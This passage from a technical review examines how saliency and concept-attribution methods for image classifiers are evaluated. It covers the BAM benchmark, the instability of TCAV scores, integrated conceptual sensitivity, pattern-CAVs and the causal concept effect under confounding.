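$$\lVert f(x+\delta)-f(x)\rVert^2-\eta_1\lVert\delta\rVert^2+\mathcal{R},$$

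where $f$ stands for the model's raw class scores. The first term keeps those scores close to their original values. The second has a minus sign, so it rewards a strong patch and prevents the trivial solution of no patch at all. Yang and Kim set its weight, $\eta_1$, to 0.01. The last term, $\mathcal{R}$, penalises impossible pixel values and changes outside the patch. Nothing in the formula asks for a dog. The result looks like one because the optimisation starts from one and does not have to move far. In one of their examples the squared change in the class scores is only 0.2, yet the dog is plain to see.

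Let $a_x$ be the region's attribution in picture $x$ without the patch, and $b_x$ its attribution with the patch. A method passes on that picture if the two differ by less than a threshold $t$, as a fraction of $a_x$, and the rate is the share of pictures on which it passes:

$$\mathrm{IIR}=\frac{1}{|X_{\text{corr}}|}\sum_{x\in X_{\text{corr}}}\mathbf{1}\big[\,|b_x-a_x|<t\,a_x\,\big].$$

Yang and Kim set $t$ at 10% because they judged by eye that people can see a larger change in most of the maps. A region that goes from 0.30 to 0.32 changes by about 7% and passes, while one that goes from 0.30 to 0.36 changes by 20% and fails. A region that goes from 0.010 to 0.012 also changes by 20% and fails, although nobody would notice the difference.

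The test can use any model whose gradients are available. The package documentation by Yang and Kim specifies the network trained on scenes alone and 100 pictures of bamboo forest. That network never saw a pasted object in its BAM training, but the test doesn't require a model that has learned to ignore dogs. The patch is harmless because of how its pixels were tuned, while the dogs in the standard set are unimportant to the scene model because of how it was trained. Yang and Kim therefore expect a dog in the standard set to get little attribution from the scene model, but they expect the harmless patch to leave the attribution where it was, whether high or low.

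However, an accurate explanation can change even when the model's output stays the same. Suppose a patch of bamboo adds 2 to the score for "bamboo forest", and after the optimisation some pixels in the same region add 5 while others subtract 3. The total is still 2, but an accurate map that counts only positive values would rise from 2 to 5. Some of the failures on this test may have this cause.

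Neither rate applies to TCAV. Both need an attribution for each picture, because they count the pictures whose attributions meet a condition, and TCAV is a global method that returns one score for a whole class. TCAV does compute a directional derivative for each picture, and someone could build a similar test from those derivatives, but Yang and Kim tested only the final score.

### The methods in the 2019 comparison

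Yang and Kim compared TCAV with six pixel methods on their ResNet50 models. All six use gradients, or something close to them, to trace a class score back through the network.

| Method | How it scores the picture |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient ("vanilla gradient") | How fast the class score changes when a pixel changes slightly |
| Gradient × Input | The plain gradient multiplied by the pixel's own value |
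| SmoothGrad | The average of the gradients over many noisy copies of the picture |
| Integrated Gradients | Gradients added up on the way from a baseline image to the picture, multiplied by the pixel's distance from the baseline |
| Guided Backpropagation | A gradient that drops negative signals on its way back to the pixels |
| GradCAM | The gradient at the last convolutional layer, which gives a coarse map of regions |

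For TCAV they used a single concept, "dog". They trained its CAVs on 100 BAM pictures with a dog as positive examples and 100 scenes with nothing pasted in as negative examples. They computed TCAV scores after each block of the network and at the final layer of class scores, tested them with a two-sided t-test, and discarded those with a p-value above 0.01. They then averaged the scores from the remaining layers to get the model's TCAV score.

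### Results across models

TCAV and GradCAM scored highest on the main contrast test, which covered 10,000 pictures. The maps of most methods changed in the right direction between the object model and the scene model, but by very different amounts. These differences are hard to judge by eye over many pictures. Yang and Kim also varied the size and position of the objects and found that the contrast scores remained consistent.

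The BAM paper compares each method's series of relative contrasts with the fall in bamboo forest accuracy when the dog is removed. TCAV's series had the highest correlation with the falls, closely followed by GradCAM's. The other methods changed much less. Guided Backpropagation barely changed from one network to the next, and the edges of the dog stayed visible in its maps at every $k$. This agrees with the randomisation experiment by Adebayo and colleagues.

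A high correlation is easier to get here than it sounds. The drops in accuracy form a step between $k=0.6$ and $k=0.7$. A method that gave the dog one fixed importance in the first six networks and a lower one in the last four would have a correlation of 0.97 with these drops. A straight decline from $k=0.1$ to $k=1.0$ would reach 0.87. The reason to expect rarer dogs to matter more is the probability that a picture with a dog shows a bamboo forest, but a method whose scores followed that probability would reach only 0.59. The correlation also ignores the size of the change, so a map in which the dog fades by 1% can score as well as one in which it disappears. The result separates methods that respond to the change in the networks from methods that don't, but it would be a mistake to read much into the gap between TCAV and GradCAM.

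It is also unclear which pictures produced these numbers. The accuracy drops are for bamboo forests, but the package's image set for the relative contrast has 200 pictures of dogs in bedrooms. For the $k=0.1$ network, every training picture with a dog was a bamboo forest, so a dog in a bedroom is evidence against "bedroom". A faithful explanation of why that network answered "bedroom" should give the dog no positive importance, and the test would give it a lower score for this. If the published contrasts come from the bedroom pictures, agreement with the accuracy drops is not clearly a good sign, at least for the networks trained without dogs in bedrooms.

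### Results for single pictures

GradCAM and the plain gradient did best on input dependence. Random masks give a rate of 50%, since a region chosen without regard to the object is as likely to gain importance as to lose it. Yang and Kim point out that the plain gradient needs the least computation of any method, because many of the others compute it first and then add further steps. They used 100 pictures each to test input dependence and input independence, so a rate of 80% would have a standard error of about four points, and small gaps between methods mean little.

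The results for the harmless patch were the most alarming. For most of the methods other than GradCAM and the plain gradient, adding the patch changed the attribution of the dog region by more than 10% in over 80% of the pictures. The formula counts drops as well as rises, but the example maps show the dog clearly highlighted, most of all in Guided Backpropagation. Someone looking at such a map would conclude that the network had used a dog to recognise a bamboo forest, when the dog had hardly changed any of the network's class scores. Yang and Kim also measured the average size of the change, without a threshold, and the ranking of the methods stayed roughly the same.

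Part of the cause is that Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients both multiply gradients by something that depends directly on the pixel's value. If the gradient at a pixel is 0.5 and the pixel goes from 0.2 to 0.8, the Gradient × Input score goes from 0.1 to 0.4, even though the gradient has not changed. Yang and Kim conclude that researchers should reconsider the common habit of multiplying an explanation by the picture before displaying it. The multiplication makes maps sharper by adding detail from the picture itself.

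GradCAM does well on BAM, but the results don't show how much of this comes from its formula and how much from the layer it uses. It works on the last convolutional layer, where each unit covers a large area and much of the fine detail is lost, while the other five methods go back to the pixels. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022) argues that applying methods at different layers skews comparisons between them, and evaluates them all at the same layers.

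### Why the rankings disagree

The plain gradient does well on the input dependence and input independence rates but poorly on model contrast. Yang and Kim take this to mean that the scores complement one another, and say that the best method depends on which mistakes the user most needs to avoid. None of the scores is safe to use alone. For example, a uniform grey map never changes, so it would score 100% on input independence, but 0% on input dependence and 0 on model contrast.

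Later comparisons that used other measures found the same disagreement. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, found that different scores for attribution maps seem to measure different things, and that results on one dataset do not necessarily apply to another. They also found that methods with attractive theoretical properties do not always beat methods that need less computation. Similarly, the plain gradient was competitive in Yang and Kim's tests. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) compared methods on three collections of satellite and aerial images. On one score, GradCAM was the best explanation method for two collections and a different method was best for the third, but random maps beat every real method on that score in two of the three.

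Researchers have used BAM's pictures since 2019, but not always its scores. *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* applied the false positive test to eBAM, its enlarged version of the dataset, which has 80 object classes and 100 scene classes. Many of the objects cut from MSCOCO were tiny, unrecognisable fragments, so the researchers put each one on a black background, ran an object detector on it, and kept it only if the detector gave the right label with more than 50% confidence. BAM's objects also come from MSCOCO, so some of them may be fragments too. The eBAM test used 378,830 pictures and left out methods that repeatedly alter a picture, because they would have taken too long.

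Wang and Wang (2021), in *Self-Interpretable Model with Transformation Equivariant Interpretation*, trained a network that produces its own heat maps, once on BAM's object labels and once on its scene labels. The maps were supposed to highlight the object in the first case and the scene in the second. Wang and Wang showed maps for a few example pictures and judged them by eye. Most of the rival methods' maps looked reasonable on upright pictures, but Wang and Wang's looked better on rotated or shifted ones. They did not compute the contrast score, which Yang and Kim designed to replace this kind of visual judgement.

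### False positives only

Yang and Kim say the main limit of their scores is that they test only for false positives. Other researchers would have to develop tests for false negatives, which are features that a model relies on but an explanation leaves out. BAM's design makes false positives much easier to catch because the standard set is balanced, so a scene model does not need the dog. But the design does not determine which parts of a bedroom the model uses instead. The model might rely on the bed and ignore the window, so an explanation that leaves out the window may be correct.

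Other benchmarks make the same compromise. *XAI-TRIS* (2023), a set of synthetic images in which the informative pixels are known, allows for a model that uses only some of them. One of its measures therefore divides the importance that falls on informative pixels by the total importance in the map. A map that puts 30 of its 40 units of importance on informative pixels scores 0.75, whether those 30 units cover all of the informative pixels or just a few.

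The model contrast score is low for a method that misses the dog in the object model, because the score subtracts the dog's importance in the scene model from its importance in the object model. But the score tests only the object. TCAV could correctly report that "dog" matters to the object model and miss another concept the model relies on without lowering its score.

### How much it showed about concept methods

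The comparison was encouraging for TCAV, but it was a small test of concept methods. TCAV was the only concept method included, so it ranked high only against pixel methods, and the score means something different for TCAV than for them. It was tested on one of the three scores, with one concept, dogs. Dogs are solid objects with a clear outline, so success with them is little evidence that TCAV works for textures or colours, the concepts for which people most need an alternative to saliency maps.

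The "dog" CAV may not have represented dogs in particular. The positive pictures all had a pasted dog and the negative ones had nothing pasted in, so a linear classifier could separate them by detecting any pasted object. Negative examples with pasted birds and backpacks would have forced it to find something specific to dogs.

Averaging over layers causes another problem, because different layers may pass the t-test for significance in the two models. Suppose "dog" scores 0.9 and 1.0 in two late layers of the object model, and the only layer that passes in the scene model is an early one with a score of 0.4. The contrast is 0.95 minus 0.4, or 0.55, but it compares different layers as well as different models. The t-test also causes a problem specific to the scene model. If that model ignores dogs, an accurate score for "dog" should look like the score of a random direction, and the test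 is designed to discard such scores. The average would then include only layers where "dog" passed by mistake, and it is unclear what score the model should get if no layer passes.

Been Kim helped to design both TCAV and the test, so one of the people who knew best how to set up TCAV also helped to choose the concept and the rule for combining layers. Kim and colleagues had good reason to want a harder check on their method than captioned photographs could provide, and anyone can repeat the experiment because the BAM data, models and code are public. Kim also coauthored the later study by Schrouff and colleagues, so that study is not a fully independent check either.

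Yang and Kim's baseline gives the clearest reason for caution. To measure the contrast TCAV produces without a real concept, they replaced the dog CAVs with CAVs for random pictures. A random direction should be no more relevant to one model than to the other, so the two TCAV scores should have been about equal. But the scene model's score was higher, and the contrast was −0.3.

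## Concepts that a network encodes but does not use

In 2021, Schrouff and colleagues showed that TCAV can give a high score to a concept that a network encodes but does not use. They demonstrated this on a toy dataset, proposed a new concept score, and compared it with TCAV on BAM. The error is similar to the false contrast that Yang and Kim found with random CAVs, but it occurs with real concepts.

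### A network that ignores colour

The toy dataset, BARS, comes from *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*. Each 100 by 100 pixel image shows one bar, red or green and horizontal or vertical, on a noisy black background. In the balanced version, colour and orientation are independent, so knowing the colour doesn't help predict the orientation.

Schrouff and colleagues trained a small three-layer network to classify the orientation of a bar, and it was correct on every test picture. When they changed only the bar's colour, the output probability changed by 0.0011 on average, so by the definition of reliance, the network hardly relies on colour.

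The network trained to name the bars' orientation also encodes their colour. Linear classifiers trained on its activations separated red bars from green ones perfectly in all three layers. Schrouff and colleagues trained a second network to name the colour, and classifiers looking for orientation in its activations did little better than chance. They scored 0.59, 0.54 and 0.51 in the three layers, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The pictures probably explain the difference. The total amounts of red and green are enough to tell the colour, and almost any layer will pass that information on. Telling the orientation requires working out how the bright pixels are arranged, which isn't needed to name the colour.

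In the orientation network, moving the activations in the colour direction raised the output in the first two layers and lowered it in the third. The derivatives were smaller than those for orientation, but TCAV still rated colour as significant in two of the three layers.

*Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* reports the opposite for balanced bars, where TCAV gave colour an importance of zero. The results may agree more than they seem to, because a raw TCAV score of 0 means that moving towards the concept never raises the class score, which normally indicates a strong negative influence rather than unimportance. If "zero" instead means that colour failed a significance test, the two experiments do conflict, perhaps because the networks or the tests differed.

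### How a tiny effect scores 1

The problem is easiest to see in the last hidden layer of a network with two classes. The network multiplies the activations $a$ by weights $w$, adds a constant $b$, and turns the sum into a probability with the function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. The derivative of that probability along a CAV $v$ is

$$S=\sigma'(w\cdot a+b)\,(w\cdot v).$$

The slope $\sigma'$ is always positive, so the sign of $S$ depends only on $w\cdot v$, which is the same for every picture. The TCAV score in this layer is therefore 1 if $w\cdot v$ is positive and 0 otherwise, however little the concept matters.

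Suppose the layer has two units, one for orientation and one for colour, and the probability of "vertical" is $\sigma(4a_1+0.01a_2)$. With the CAVs (1, 0) for orientation and (0, 1) for colour, $w\cdot v$ is 4 for orientation and 0.01 for colour. Both are positive, so both concepts get a TCAV score of 1, even though orientation has 400 times the weight of colour.

If a different batch of example pictures tilted the colour CAV by about half a degree, to roughly (−0.01, 1), $w\cdot v$ would be −0.04 + 0.01, or −0.03, and the score for colour would drop from 1 to 0. The same tilt would not change the score for orientation. When Schrouff and colleagues re-estimated the CAV in their experiments, the scores of unused concepts were typically either 0 or 1 and flipped between the two.

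A network's weak response to colour can produce two kinds of error. If small tilts in the CAV swamp the response, the score is random. If the response is weak but steady, every CAV gives the same extreme score. Repeating the analysis with new pictures reveals the first error but not the second.

Significance tests do not solve the problem either. Schrouff and colleagues trained each CAV on 100 resampled sets of pictures and, for each set, trained ten more CAVs after shuffling the concept labels. They accepted a CAV only if fewer than 5% of the shuffled versions separated new pictures as well as it did. This test can reject a concept that the network does not encode, such as orientation in the colour network, but it cannot reject colour in the orientation network, where the classifiers are perfect. Comparing a concept's scores with those of the shuffled CAVs is a useful second check, but it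 tests only whether an effect differs from chance, so a very small effect can pass.

### Why the best contrast for TCAV is 0.5

These errors change the meaning of the model contrast score. A concept that a model depends on should raise the class score in every picture, giving a TCAV score of 1, while an unused concept should score 0.5. The ideal contrast is therefore 1 minus 0.5, or 0.5.

Yang and Kim marked their chart of contrast scores "higher is better" and ranked TCAV first, but for TCAV a higher contrast is not better above 0.5. The object model's score cannot exceed 1, so a contrast of 0.8 requires a score of 0.2 or less in the scene model. By TCAV's measure, dogs would then count against a scene in most pictures, although the scene model does not need the dogs. A contrast of 1.00, the highest possible, requires a score of 0 in the scene model, which is the largest possible error about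 that model.

TCAV counts only derivatives above zero, so a model whose derivative is exactly zero in every picture also scores 0, and the contrast is again 1.00. In that case, the negative reading comes from how TCAV treats zeros, not from the network's behavior.

The BARS results contain both kinds of error. Schrouff and colleagues calculated a contrast for each resampled CAV, then reported the median and the range of the middle 95%. For colour, the contrast between the two networks had a median of 0.93 in the first layer and 1.00 in the third, with a range from 0 to 1 in both. In the second layer, the median and both ends of the range were 0.00, so colour scored as high for the network that does not use it as for the network that depends on it almost every time.

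The ranges are more informative than the medians. If the contrasts are all 0 or 1, their median will almost always be 0 or 1 too, even when their average is 0.5.

On BAM there is a further complication, because the unused concept has ten classes to affect. Schrouff and colleagues subtract the highest of the ten scores:

$$\mathrm{MCS}_C=\mathrm{TCAV}_{C,C}(F_1)-\max_k \mathrm{TCAV}_{k,C}(F_2).$$

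Here $F_1$ is the model that has concept $C$ as one of its labels, and $k$ runs over the classes of the other model, $F_2$. If each of the ten scores were an independent coin flip between 0 and 1, all ten would be 0 once in 1,024 times. The highest score would nearly always be 1, so the contrast would nearly always be 0. The ideal contrast of 0.5 therefore requires the highest score to be near 0.5, and averaging many coin flips will not produce it.

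### Adding up the effect along a path

Schrouff and colleagues' alternative, integrated conceptual sensitivity (ICS), keeps the size of the effect. It borrows its method from Integrated Gradients, but follows a path through a layer's activations instead of the pixels. Let $a$ be the activations for a picture and $a'$ those for a baseline, a starting point that is meant to lack the relevant information. For a CAV of length 1,

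$$\mathrm{ICS}_C^k(a,a')=\big[(a-a')\cdot v_C\big]\int_0^1\nabla h_k\big(a'+t(a-a')\big)\cdot v_C\,dt.$$

The factor in square brackets is the distance between the picture and the baseline in the concept's direction. The integral is the average derivative in that direction along the path. An unused concept should get a value near 0 for each picture. The score for a class is the average over its pictures, so ICS can explain a single prediction or a whole class.

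The user has to choose the baseline. It can be the activations for a black image, a white image, random noise or the average picture. It can also be the nearest point at which the network is completely undecided, which Schrouff and colleagues call the entropy-maximising baseline. Two other choices are specific to concepts. The concept-occluding baseline moves the activations onto the flat boundary between the concept pictures and the others. The concept-forgetting baseline subtracts a fixed amount $\lambda$ of the concept:

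$$a'=a-\lambda v_C.$$

With this last choice the integral has a simple solution. The path runs exactly along the CAV, so adding up the derivatives gives the total change in the output:

$$\mathrm{ICS}_C^k(a,a')=\lambda\int_0^1\nabla h_k(a'+t\lambda v_C)\cdot v_C\,dt=h_k(a)-h_k(a').$$

The score is the model's probability for the class minus its probability after the subtraction.

In the two-unit example, the network gives a picture with activations (1, 1) a probability of $\sigma(4.01)$, or 0.982, of being "vertical". With $\lambda = 2$, subtracting orientation moves the activations to (−1, 1) and lowers the probability to 0.018, so orientation has an ICS of 0.964. Subtracting colour instead moves the activations to (1, −1) and barely changes the probability, so colour has an ICS of 0.0004. Tilting the colour CAV moved the TCAV score from 1 to 0, but it only changes the ICS to about −0.001.

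The trained BARS networks behaved similarly. For single pictures, ICS was close to 0 for colour and close to 0.5 or −0.5 for orientation, depending on whether the bar was vertical or horizontal. With a black-image baseline, the median contrasts for both concepts in all three layers were between 0.33 and 0.56, and none of the 95% ranges included 0.

### The retest on BAM

Schrouff and colleagues tested three object concepts and three scene concepts on BAM, using their fine-tuned ResNet50 and EfficientNet-B3 networks. For the scene concepts, they subtracted the object model's score from the scene model's. The table shows the medians and 95% ranges for the last layer of ResNet50, with a concept-forgetting baseline and $\lambda=100$ for ICS.

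| Concept | Contrast with TCAV | Contrast with ICS |
|---|---|---|
| Backpack | 0.00 (0.00 to 1.00) | 0.75 (0.70 to 0.79) |
| Bird | 1.00 (0.00 to 1.00) | 0.73 (0.66 to 0.77) |
| Dog | 1.00 (0.00 to 1.00) | 0.75 (0.70 to 0.79) |
| Bamboo forest | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.89) | 0.92 (0.90 to 0.94) |
| Bedroom | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.90 (0.87 to 0.92) |
| Bowling alley | 0.06 (0.00 to 1.00) | 0.83 (0.79 to 0.87) |

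For four of the six concepts, the TCAV range runs from 0 to 1. Someone testing "dog" could find a perfect contrast or none, depending on which set of pictures they used. This makes the 2019 ranking, which put TCAV first based on one concept, look much less secure. ICS separated the two models for all six concepts, with narrow ranges.

The result for "bedroom" is the most serious because it is stable. A contrast of 0 means that the concept scored as high for some class in the object model as for bedrooms in the scene model, even though a bedroom background doesn't help to recognise a dog or a backpack in BAM's balanced pictures.

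The object model does encode scenes, however. Schrouff and colleagues found that linear classifiers could identify scenes from both the shallow and the deep layers of both models, but could identify objects well only from the deep layers of the object model. So the object model encodes "bedroom" without needing it, just as the orientation network encodes colour. "Dog" in the scene model is closer to a concept that the network has not clearly encoded, and a CAV for it may not point towards dogs.

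The dog's median of 1.00 is harder to explain. By the published formula, all ten scene classes must have scored 0 in at least half of the resamples, which independent coin flips would almost never produce. Schrouff and colleagues trained their BAM CAVs with a method that sets many weights to exactly zero, so some derivatives may have been exactly zero too. Counting the zero derivatives separately would show whether this guess is right.

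### What can make ICS too small

ICS worked much worse in the earlier layers of ResNet50. The median contrast for "dog" was 0.00 after the block with 512 filters, 0.07 after the one with 1,024 and 0.48 after the one with 2,048. This is partly expected, because shallow layers do not represent objects in a form that a linear classifier can find, so a "dog" CAV from such a layer may have little to do with dogs. But shallow layers do encode scenes, and the contrast for "bedroom" was still only 0.10 after the 512-filter block. TCAV's median there was 0.55, close to its ideal, though the scores ranged from 0.32 to 0.69.

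The baseline matters even more. In the last layer, replacing the concept-forgetting baseline with a black image reduced the contrast for "dog" from 0.75 to 0.17, and the entropy-maximising baseline reduced it to 0.05. For "bamboo forest", the three figures were 0.92, 0.21 and 0.03, so the entropy-maximising baseline also reversed the order of the two concepts. All of these contrasts were still reliably above 0, so ICS can show that a concept matters more to one model than to the other, but it does not measure how much the concept matters.

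No baseline is obviously the right one. The BARS network gave a black image, which is supposed to contain no information, a 62% chance of being vertical, and gave a white image a 100% chance. The concept-forgetting baseline requires the user to choose $\lambda$. A very small value hardly changes the output, so every concept looks unimportant, while a very large value lets almost any direction eventually change the output. Schrouff and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 100 on BAM and left the tuning for later work.

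Subtracting a vector from the activations also differs from removing a dog from a photograph, because, as Schrouff and colleagues point out, there may be no picture that produces the altered activations. They also found that an invisible change to a picture could flip the CAV classifier's output for the concept while leaving the network's prediction the same. The direction a linear classifier finds can therefore match neither what a person sees nor what the network uses.

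A shortage of concept pictures makes ICS smaller too. A layer in a large network can have hundreds of thousands of activations, while a user may have about 100 pictures of a concept. Many different directions will then separate the pictures equally well, and most of them will be nearly perpendicular to the one the network uses. For the last layer of a two-class network with the entropy-maximising baseline, Schrouff and colleagues derive

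$$\mathrm{ICS}_C(a,a')=\left(\frac{v_C\cdot w}{\lVert w\rVert}\right)^2\big(\sigma(w\cdot a+b)-0.5\big).$$

The squared term is the squared cosine of the angle between the CAV and the network's weights, so if the cosine falls from 1 to 0.5, the score falls to a quarter. On BARS, cutting the number of pictures per activation from 30 to 0.1 reduced the contrast from 0.45 to 0.15. Adding flipped and recoloured copies of the concept pictures improved the BAM results in most layers with the concept-forgetting baseline, but hardly at all when the baseline was a black image.

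A low ICS score can therefore mean either that the network does not use the concept or that the CAV is poor. This ambiguity affects a test that Schrouff and colleagues ran on an ordinary ImageNet network. For the class "basketball", TCAV gave scores of 0.85 to a concept for perceived gender and 0.91 to one for perceived race, while the ICS scores for both were indistinguishable from those of shuffled CAVs. The classifier for race was only about 75% accurate, so the low ICS score for race is weak evidence that race had no influence. Schrouff and colleagues warn that the result does not prove the network unbiased. Their user study, in which ICS scores helped people predict a network's answers, is evidence that the scores are useful, but it cannot show whether a low score reflects an unused concept or a poor CAV.

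### Finding the right direction

ICS changes what happens after the user finds a CAV. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) argue that the CAV itself is often wrong. A linear classifier is trained to find the direction that best separates two sets of pictures, which is not always the direction in which the concept changes the activations. Unrelated variation also affects the classifier's direction, because avoiding a noisy unit makes the separation cleaner.

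Suppose that adding a concept raises each of two activations by 1, so its true direction is (1, 1). The network's output is $a_1-a_2$, which does not change when both activations rise by the same amount, so the network is insensitive to the concept. The TCAV score can still be 1 or 0, depending only on which activation varies more. If the second activation has four times the variance of the first, the best separating direction is (1, 0.25), the derivative along it is 0.75 and the TCAV score is 1. If the first has four times the variance of the second, the direction is (0.25, 1), the derivative is −0.75 and the TCAV score is 0.

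In a similar two-dimensional experiment, Pahde and colleagues rotated the noise, and the sensitivity changed with it. Their remedy, the pattern-CAV, is the average activation of the concept pictures minus the average of the others. In the calculation above, that gives (1, 1) and a derivative of exactly 0. They also inserted known concepts into pictures for three datasets so that they could measure the true change in activations. Pattern-CAVs matched that change better than classifier-based CAVs in all 13 convolutional layers of the network they examined, although the classifiers were still better at detecting whether a picture contained the concept.

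Pahde and colleagues' main test of TCAV scores used FunnyBirds, a dataset of computer-generated birds. In their version, each of the ten classes has one defining part, such as the wing or beak, and all the other parts are random. A network has to use the defining part, so this tests for false negatives, which BAM does not. They measured how far the TCAV score was from 0.5. Pattern-CAVs reached the maximum distance on all three networks, but classifier-based CAVs did so on only one.

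That measure is highest for scores of 0 and 1, so it favors extreme scores even when they have the wrong sign. Schrouff and colleagues had found that extreme scores are common for unused concepts too. The two-dimensional experiment shows that pattern-CAVs can avoid this error in principle. The scenes in BAM's object model would be a good test of whether they avoid it in a large network, but Pahde and colleagues did not use BAM.

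Pattern-CAVs still depend on the pictures without the concept. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept activation vectors*, point out that the choice of these pictures is rather arbitrary and can strongly affect the result. A pattern-CAV is the difference between the averages for pictures with and without the concept, so any shift in the second average moves the CAV by the same amount. Schnoor and colleagues also showed that an attacker can manipulate a CAV to push the scores of chosen classes towards 0 or 1. Nicolson and colleagues found that a CAV for one concept may partly represent another, and that it may represent the concept only in one part of the picture. They recommend comparing the CAVs of related concepts and checking several layers before interpreting a score.

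### More pictures do not steady the score

Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, worked out how much collecting more pictures helps with unstable scores. They kept the concept pictures fixed and varied the number of random ones, $N$. The variance of the CAV falls in proportion to $1/N$, so ten times as many random pictures give a tenth of the variance. The variance of the derivatives falls at the same rate. They confirmed the pattern for CAVs on image, tabular and text data, and on models that combine images with text.

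The variance of the TCAV score often stopped falling. Wenkmann and Garreau attribute this to pictures whose derivative is at or near zero, because a tiny change in the CAV can reverse the derivative's sign. They recommend averaging the scores from several CAVs, each trained on a modest number of random pictures. If an unused concept scores 0 or 1 with equal probability, a single score has a standard deviation of 0.5, while the average of 25 independent scores has a standard deviation of 0.1.

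Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, object to dividing the pictures among many CAVs because each CAV is then less accurate. In their model, if one CAV uses all the pictures and a concept's real positive effect is twice the standard error, the expected TCAV score is 0.98. Splitting the pictures into 25 batches makes each standard error five times larger and lowers the expected score to 0.66. Averaging helps with an unused concept, whose score should be 0.5, but it can make a concept with a weak real effect look unused.

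They propose to train one CAV on all the pictures and replace the yes-or-no count with a gradual one. For picture $i$, let $S_i$ be the derivative and $\tau_i$ its standard error, which comes from the uncertainty in the CAV. With $m$ pictures, the score is

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Phi\!\left(\frac{S_i}{\tau_i}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Each term is the estimated probability that the true derivative is positive. A derivative of 0.02 with a standard error of 0.04 contributes 0.69, where TCAV would count it as 1.

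This is an improvement, but it does not reliably give an unused concept a score of 0.5. If the true derivative is exactly zero, each term is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. In the last layer of a two-class network, $S_i/\tau_i$ is the same for every picture, so averaging over the pictures doesn't reduce the variation. The standard deviation of the score drops from 0.5 to 0.29, but there is still a one-in-ten chance of a score above 0.9.

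The gradual count also doesn't distinguish a small effect from a large one. It measures how certain the sign of an effect is, and with enough pictures the sign of any real effect becomes certain. For a network like the one in the two-unit example, the score for colour would approach 1 as the number of pictures grew, even though colour changes the probability by less than a thousandth.

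## When the object is correlated with the label

In BAM's standard set, the pasted objects carry no information about the scene. Ordinary photographs are rarely so balanced, and concept-based explanation is harder when an object predicts the label. In *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, Goyal, Feder and colleagues, including BAM coauthor Been Kim, built unbalanced variants of BAM, with an object more common in one scene than in another, and measured how much the object changed the classifier's output.

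### Cars and bicycles

Goyal and colleagues imagine a classifier that recognises bicycles. In its training photographs, the presence of a car has a 0.8 correlation with that of a bicycle, but the classifier has learned not to rely on cars. Editing the cars out hardly changes the bicycle score. Many explanation methods would still name "car" as a reason for the prediction, because most pictures with a high bicycle score also contain a car. Statisticians call this problem confounding.

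The causal concept effect (CaCE) is the average change in a model's output when someone adds a concept to pictures or removes it and keeps everything else fixed. The definition uses the do-operator, a notation from the theory of causation. Here $do(C=1)$ means putting concept $C$ into every picture, whatever the picture would otherwise have contained:

$$\mathrm{CaCE}(C,f)=\mathbb{E}[f(I)\mid do(C=1)]-\mathbb{E}[f(I)\mid do(C=0)].$$

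$I$ is a picture, $f(I)$ is the classifier's score for one class, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over pictures. The plain conditional difference, which Goyal and colleagues call ConExp, has no do-operator:

$$\mathrm{ConExp}(C,f)=\mathbb{E}[f(I)\mid C=1]-\mathbb{E}[f(I)\mid C=0].$$

It compares pictures that happen to contain the concept with pictures that happen not to, and those two groups can differ in other ways.

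Suppose there are 100 pictures of bathrooms and 100 of showers, and an object appears in 60 of the bathrooms and 40 of the showers. A perfect classifier that ignores the object gives every bathroom a bathroom score of 1 and every shower a score of 0. Of the 100 pictures with the object, 60 are bathrooms, so their average score is 0.6. The average for the other 100 is 0.4. The conditional difference is 0.2, even though adding or removing the object doesn't change any score, so the CaCE is 0.

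A classifier that uses only the object might give a score of 0.6 when the object is present and 0.4 when it is absent. Its conditional difference is also 0.20, but its CaCE is 0.20 as well. The conditional difference therefore doesn't distinguish a classifier that ignores the object from one that uses only the object.

CaCE can also miss an object's effect, because it is an average in which rises and falls cancel out. If an object raises the score by 0.3 in half the pictures and lowers it by 0.3 in the rest, the CaCE is 0 even though the classifier relies on the object every time. *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for explanations of language models, defines both the average CaCE and a version for single inputs.

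### Bathrooms and showers

CaCE is easy to measure with BAM's objects and scenes, because a program can make every picture both with and without the object. Goyal and colleagues used one object and always pasted it at the same size and in the same place, while the standard set varies both. They chose bathrooms and showers because those two scenes were the easiest to confuse. Their network was a ResNet-50 already trained to classify 365 kinds of scene from Places, the larger collection from which MiniPlaces comes. They fine-tuned it to tell the two rooms apart, using four training sets with different mixtures.

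The table gives the results for the class "bathroom". The true effect is the average change in the score when the object is added or removed. The two estimates of this effect come from generative models that don't have access to the cut-out object.

| Object in bathrooms / showers | True effect (CaCE) | TCAV score | Conditional difference | Decoder estimate | Encoder–decoder estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
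| 60% / 40% | 0.13 | 0.723 | 0.23 | 0.154 | 0.078 |
| 99% / 1% | 0.694 | 1.000 | 0.841 | 0.651 | 0.345 |
| 95% / 5% | 0.604 | 0.988 | 0.791 | 0.543 | 0.262 |
| 99% / 50% | 0.328 | 0.944 | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.291 |

The network relied on the object in all four cases. Even in the first, where guessing from the object alone would be right only 60% of the time, adding the object raised the bathroom score by 0.13. In the last case, the object is weak evidence for a bathroom, since a third of the pictures that contain it are showers. Its absence is much stronger evidence for a shower, because about 98% of the pictures without it are showers.

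The conditional difference is too high in every row, by between 0.10 and 0.19. Some rough arithmetic shows where the excess comes from. Let $d$ be the gap between the average scores of bathrooms and showers when the object is the same in both, and let $r$ be the amount by which the object's presence raises the probability that the room is a bathroom. If the object adds the same amount to every score, and the test pictures have the same mixture as the training pictures, then

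$$\mathrm{ConExp}=\mathrm{CaCE}+r\,d.$$

For the 60/40 mixture, $r$ is 0.20, so $d$ must be about 0.5. For the 99/1 mixture, $r$ is 0.98 and $d$ is only 0.15. These are approximations, since the effect surely varies from picture to picture, but they suggest that the second network used the rooms much less and partly relied on the object instead.

### Does TCAV overstate the effect?

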